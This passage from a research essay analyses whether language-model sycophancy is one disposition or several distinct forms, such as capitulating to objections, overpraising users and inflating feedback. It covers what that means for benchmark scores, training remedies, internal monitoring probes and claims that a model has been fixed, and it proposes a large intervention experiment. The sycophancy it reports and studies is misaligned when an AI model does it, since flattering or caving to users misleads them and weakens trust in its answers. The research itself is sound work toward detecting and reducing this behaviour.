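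If "sycophancy" is only a label for several separate behaviors, an overall score depends on how the test designer weights them, and nothing about the models determines which weights are right. Suppose one model capitulates 60% of the time and overpraises 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, both score 35%. Doubling the weight on capitulation raises the first model's score to 43% and lowers the second's to 27%.

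An average can also hide opposite effects. Rehani and colleagues found that obsequiousness and excitement had opposite links with trust. These links nearly cancel out in the total sycophancy score, which had a correlation of only −0.08 with trust in one of their studies. A company that checked only the total might conclude that sycophancy has little to do with trust.

Even a score for one form of sycophancy can combine different things. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) calculated seven measures of how models respond to users' opinions. Two that seem similar, the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, had a correlation of only 0.51. Larger models did better on both but were not necessarily better at correcting their own mistakes, a difference that a count of changed answers would miss. Pass-or-fail grades lose more information. In Keough's audit of Gemini models, the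 judge's rating of whether a model had refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores.

A single score that works today may also stop working. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation in four ability tests among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four later models. With so few models, the decline is uncertain. But if developers begin to train against some forms of sycophancy and not others, the forms could likewise become less correlated, and an old correlation would no longer justify testing only one.

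### What to train on and what to monitor

Factual questions are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. If one disposition drives every form of sycophancy, a developer could train on those questions alone and expect less flattery too, provided the training weakens the disposition and doesn't just teach the model to repeat its first answer. If each form also has its own causes, the developer would need some examples of every form, and could concentrate on the forms that improve least when the model trains on factual questions alone.

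If one training pressure shaped separate mechanisms, the best remedy would be to change the reward and repeat the relevant stage of training, because fine-tuning the finished model on new examples would mean correcting each mechanism separately. If capitulation causes praise, training against capitulation would do more good than training against praise, which would leave the capitulation in place. If the behaviours are unrelated, each would need its own training data, and a developer would have no reason to expect that correcting one would improve the others.

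A probe that monitors a model's internals to warn when a reply is likely to be sycophantic has to detect what changes from one reply to the next in that model, but the loadings above describe differences between models. Similarly, van der Maas and colleagues note that a general factor in people's test scores does not imply that the brain has one general intelligence module.

If sycophancy were a single disposition that varied from reply to reply, one probe could detect every form. If each form also had its own causes, that probe would miss some cases. If the loadings within a model were also 0.7 for capitulation and 0.5 for praise, the shared tendency would account for 49% of the variation in capitulation and 25% of the variation in praise. Separate mechanisms would need separate probes, whether or not the same training pressure had produced them, because a probe for capitulation could miss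 excessive praise of a poem.

If one form of sycophancy causes another, a monitor should look for the earlier one. For example, detecting that a model is about to concede a point could prevent it from then congratulating the user. If the forms are unrelated, each would need its own probe, because a probe trained on a mix of examples labelled "sycophantic" might look accurate on average but miss forms that were rare in its training data.

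### Claims that a model has been fixed

If sycophancy comes from a single disposition, proportional improvements in two very different forms would be good evidence that the untested forms had improved too. If the forms share a common tendency but also have their own specific causes, the same improvements would justify some optimism about the untested forms, but one of them could still be a severe problem.

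If several forms of sycophancy share a training pressure, reducing that pressure and retraining could plausibly improve several of them, whereas a repair to the finished model would support a claim only about the form it targeted. If one form causes another, the developer should say which one they changed, because removing the effect leaves its cause in place. If the forms are unrelated, calling a model "less sycophantic" means little until the developer says which forms they mean.

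Ye and colleagues describe a recent study in which Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then reported that synthetic training data had roughly halved the relationship figure in two newer models and had also helped in other domains. The wording matters because "domains" here means subjects of conversation, such as health or money. A model that improved in all of them could still give inflated feedback on stories, if few people asking for guidance send one.

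SB 1119, a proposed California law on children's chatbots, would define "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on a user's autonomy and decisions. This definition doesn't depend on what causes the behaviour, but anyone checking compliance would still have to choose which behaviours to test.

### An experiment that would separate the structures

A decisive experiment would measure every form of sycophancy in the same models, then change one form at a time and measure them all again. Existing studies have done parts of this. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on the same checkpoints, and Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of one model on different preference pairs.

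Prompts that test different forms of sycophancy should use the same situation. For example, a woman has written an article arguing that her town should close its swimming pool. The article gives a false figure for the pool's cost and describes how she shouted at a councillor. In separate conversations, she can ask about the cost, ask whether the pool should close, object to a correct answer, request feedback on the article, or ask whether she was right to shout. Researchers can score any of the replies for excessive praise. Each conversation also needs a version in which the claim, the article or the behaviour is a stranger's, so that researchers don't mistake a model's ignorance or general politeness for sycophancy.

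Several hundred such situations would be enough to compare individual prompts as well as averages. The researchers should use two tests of each form and repeat every measurement to separate real differences from noise. They should also keep the question format constant, because the effect of a format change could easily be mistaken for a difference between two forms. Gupta and colleagues cite a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

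The models need to be varied, because twenty models from three families provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones. Krakauer notes that language models are not independent samples, because they share training data and companies optimise them for known tests. One design would start with ten chat models from different developers. Researchers would make seven copies of each, training six against a different form of sycophancy each (opinion conformity, in-prompt deference, capitulation, inflated feedback, praise, and validation) and the seventh on neutral data. Three runs of each would give 210 models. Including all of them, however badly they turned out, would avoid the false correlations that come from studying only released models.

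The training pairs should differ in the targeted form and in as little else as possible. Broad instructions are too imprecise for this purpose. Keough told Gemini models to put truth above agreement and social cohesion, without mentioning praise, and their average score on flattery prompts fell from 3.27 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. A common disposition could explain that fall, but the instruction could also have lowered the scores by making the models less polite.

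If one disposition drives all forms of sycophancy, they should change in the same proportions whichever form the training targets. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's second test checks this without estimating loadings. It needs at least three conditions, such as two interventions and a control.

If the forms of sycophancy share a common tendency but each also has its own causes, training against one form should change that form by an extra amount and change the others in fixed proportions. These proportions depend on each form's loading, which is how strongly it reflects the common tendency. Suppose praise has a loading of 0.5 and validation 0.6. If training against capitulation lowers praise by 0.25, it should lower validation by 0.30. If training against inflated feedback lowers praise by only 0.10, it should lower validation by 0.12. These proportions would not generally hold if the forms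 caused one another, because each form would directly affect its own set of other forms.

Two further interventions would help to distinguish the remaining structures. First, researchers could repeat preference optimisation from checkpoints saved before that stage, with a weaker reward for pleasing replies. If this reduced every form of sycophancy, but training the finished models against one form changed only that form, the most likely explanation would be a shared training pressure. However, the targeted training might have missed a common tendency. To help check this, researchers could add a cue to each prompt, such as a request for reassurance. If the finished model still had a common tendency, several forms should increase together in the same situations.

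The other intervention would take place within a conversation. The researchers would write the model's first reply, with or without a compliment, and then have the user object. If the compliment made the model more likely to give in, praise would be a cause of capitulation. To test whether capitulation also causes praise, they would insert a concession and count the compliments that followed. If the behaviours are unrelated, none of these effects should appear, and the behaviours should also be uncorrelated across the untreated models.

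The researchers should analyse each of the ten starting models separately before combining the results. Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions appear to share more internal mechanisms in Gemma than in Llama, and an average of their results could describe a structure that neither model has.
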